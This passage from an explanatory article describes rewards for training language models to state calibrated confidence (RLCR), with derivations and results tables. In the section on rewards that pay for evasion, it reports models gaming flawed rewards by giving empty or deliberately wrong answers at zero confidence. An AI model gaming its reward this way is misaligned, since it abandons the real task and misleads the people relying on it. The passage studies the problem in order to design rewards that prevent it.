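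RLCR also rewards partial progress. In the earlier example, work raised a model's chance of being right from 30% to 90%. This gains 0.81 − 0.09 = 0.72 points under RLCR, compared with 0.6 under binary grading. Raising the chance only from 30% to 50% gains 0.16 points under RLCR, but nothing under a penalty of 3 for errors. RLCR rewards progress less than binary grading does when the chance of being right is very low. Going from no chance to a 10% chance gains 0.01 points under RLCR and 0.1 under binary grading.

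### Confidence rewards that pay for evasion

Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the squared error alone, an honest model's expected score is −p(1 − p). The best possible score is zero, and the model can get it either by being certainly right or, without any knowledge, by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating zero confidence.

Replacing the squared error with a logarithmic score causes a similar problem. This score adds the logarithm of q for a right answer and of 1 − q for a wrong one. It also rewards honesty, but together with the point for correctness it gives an honest model

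p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

| Chance of being right | Squared error alone | RLCR | Correctness plus logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | −0.09 | 0.01 | −0.23 |
| 25% | −0.19 | 0.06 | −0.31 |
| 50% | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 75% | −0.19 | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the last column, the reward falls until p reaches about 27%, so when two answers are both below that point, the less likely one gets a higher reward. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence gets more reward than an honest attempt until p reaches about 65%. A larger reward for correctness would shrink this range but never remove it, because the logarithm has no lower limit.

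Damani and colleagues tested both failures. They took a model they had already trained for accuracy and trained it further on the squared error alone. Its accuracy fell to zero, and it gave empty or trivial answers with zero confidence. They tested the logarithmic score on a toy task in which the model sees up to five random draws from five options and predicts the next one. The model can also give an invalid answer with zero confidence. With the logarithmic score, it gave invalid answers nearly every time and got nothing right. With RLCR, it was right 34.4% of the time and almost perfectly calibrated.

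An incentive to evade doesn't always lead to evasion, however. On HotpotQA, the set of questions about supplied documents, the logarithmic version showed no sign of the trick and reached 59.5% accuracy, compared with 62.1% for RLCR.

### From thresholds to confidence scores

RLCR looks unlike a penalty for errors, but it is an average of such penalties. Suppose the score at threshold t is 1 − t for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −t for a wrong one. The model states a confidence q, and a program shows the answer only if q is above t. If t is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the average scores are

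- right answer: ∫₀^q (1 − t) dt = q − q²/2
- wrong answer: −∫₀^q t dt = −q²/2

RLCR's rewards expand to 2q − q² and −q², which are twice these, so RLCR trains the model for all thresholds at once. Wu, Liu and colleagues derived the same reward from thresholds after they tried stating a random threshold in each prompt and that failed. Averaging over the thresholds in advance removes the noise of drawing a new one for each problem.

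The scale of the scores also matters. With scores of 1, 0 and −t/(1 − t), averaging over t gives q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. A wrong answer with 99% confidence then loses about 3.6 points, compared with 0.98 under RLCR, while a right answer earns about 1 point under either. Tan and colleagues include this reward in their experiments as one that penalizes underconfidence less than overconfidence.

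They also prove a more general result about smooth rewards that depend only on the stated confidence and on whether the answer is right. Such a reward never encourages a model to misstate its confidence or to prefer a less likely answer exactly when it is a weighted average of threshold scores, plus one fixed amount for right answers and another for wrong ones. The amount for right answers must be at least as large as the amount for wrong ones. These amounts are the rewards at zero confidence, so comparing them is a quick test for whether a reward encourages evasion. RLCR passes because a right answer with zero confidence earns 0, the same as a wrong one. The squared error alone fails because the right answer earns −1 and the wrong one 0. Doubling the weight of the squared error in RLCR fails for the same reason, and that was the version that made a model give up on hard questions.

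A program can also use the stated confidence of models without such training. Zong and colleagues ranked GPT-5 mini's answers to PopQA by stated confidence and kept only the top 56%, the same share of questions that the model answered with the I-CALM prompt. About 68% of these answers were right, compared with 64.5% of those given with the I-CALM prompt. For Llama 3 8B, the I-CALM prompt worked better.

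### Results of RLCR

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, after removing one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of them. They then tested it on HotpotQA questions with all the relevant paragraphs and on six other datasets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense. The table gives calibration error in percentage points.

| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: calibration error | Other tests: accuracy | Other tests: calibration error |
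|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 53 | 53.3% | 40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 37 | 53.9% | 46 |
| Correctness only, plus a separate classifier | 63.0% | 7 | 53.9% | 24 |
| Half a point for "I don't know" | 62.1% | 31 | 54% | 35 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 3 | 56.2% | 21 |

On HotpotQA, RLCR almost eliminated calibration error and lost less than a point of accuracy. After training on correctness alone, the model gave a confidence of 90–100% for nearly every answer, and its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. On unfamiliar tests, RLCR's calibration error was still 21 points. The RLCR-trained model also sometimes gave high confidence to contradictory answers to the same question.

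The comparison with abstention training is less conclusive. Damani and colleagues suggest that giving a model credit for "I don't know" can stop it from exploring hard questions, but the model they trained this way matched RLCR's accuracy on HotpotQA. They measured its calibration by forbidding it to abstain and asking for its confidence, although its training had never rewarded it for stating its confidence accurately.

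The separate classifier, a second 7-billion-parameter model trained to predict which answers were right, came close to RLCR. After training on mathematics, it ranked right answers above wrong ones 78% of the time, compared with 67% for RLCR's stated confidence. As with Terven and colleagues' selector, a separate component can judge answers at least as well as the answering model, though this one requires running a second large model.

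Most of RLCR's benefit comes from the reward. When the researchers asked the model trained on correctness to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence, its calibration error fell only from 37 to 34 points. The RLCR model had an error of 9 points even when it skipped the analysis, and its replies were less than half as long.

### A small model that knows when it is wrong

Wu, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics with the averaged reward and compared it with much larger models, which they asked to state their confidence. Their hardest mathematics test, BeyondAIME, has 100 problems. They also tested the models on SimpleQA, although their training of the small model included no factual questions.

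"Ranking" is the chance that a right answer gets a higher confidence than a wrong one. The points are for a program that withholds answers with less than 50% confidence and loses 1 point for each error. They are calculated from the published accuracies and the share of decisions to show or withhold an answer that were correct.

| Model | BeyondAIME: accuracy | BeyondAIME: ranking | BeyondAIME: points per 100 | SimpleQA: accuracy | SimpleQA: ranking | SimpleQA: points per 100 |
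|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, original | 29.1% | 72% | −37 | 6.2% | 56% | −80 |
| Qwen3-4B, correctness only | 36.1% | 79% | −25 | – | – | – |
| Qwen3-4B, stated confidence | 39.5% | 90% | +18 | 5.8% | 70% | −40 |
| GPT-5 | 68.0% | 71% | +40 | 43.8% | 84% | +17 |

On BeyondAIME, the trained model was better than GPT-5 at judging its own answers, but GPT-5 scored more points because it solved far more problems. The training did not reduce accuracy, which was slightly higher on two AIME contests than after correctness-only training.

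Some of this skill carried over to SimpleQA. The model's ranking improved, and its calibration error fell from 82 to 46 points, about the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro's 45. But it knew so few of the answers that it should have abstained on nearly every question. It still gave a wrong answer with at least 50% confidence on at least 40% of the questions, so always abstaining would have scored 40 points higher. RLEC had the same weakness on factual recall.

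Wu, Liu and colleagues also trained the model to attach a confidence to each step of a solution, so that a reader can see which step to check. The training data had labels only for whether the final answer was right, so they had to combine the step confidences into one. If the confidences are multiplied, the model can be overconfident in each step and still have a low overall confidence, because ten steps at 80% each give only 11%. If the overall confidence is the lowest step confidence, the model can reach 11% only by giving a step 11%. On BeyondAIME, with GPT-5 judging the steps, the lowest-confidence method ranked right steps above wrong ones 79% of the time, compared with 74% for multiplication and 62% before training.
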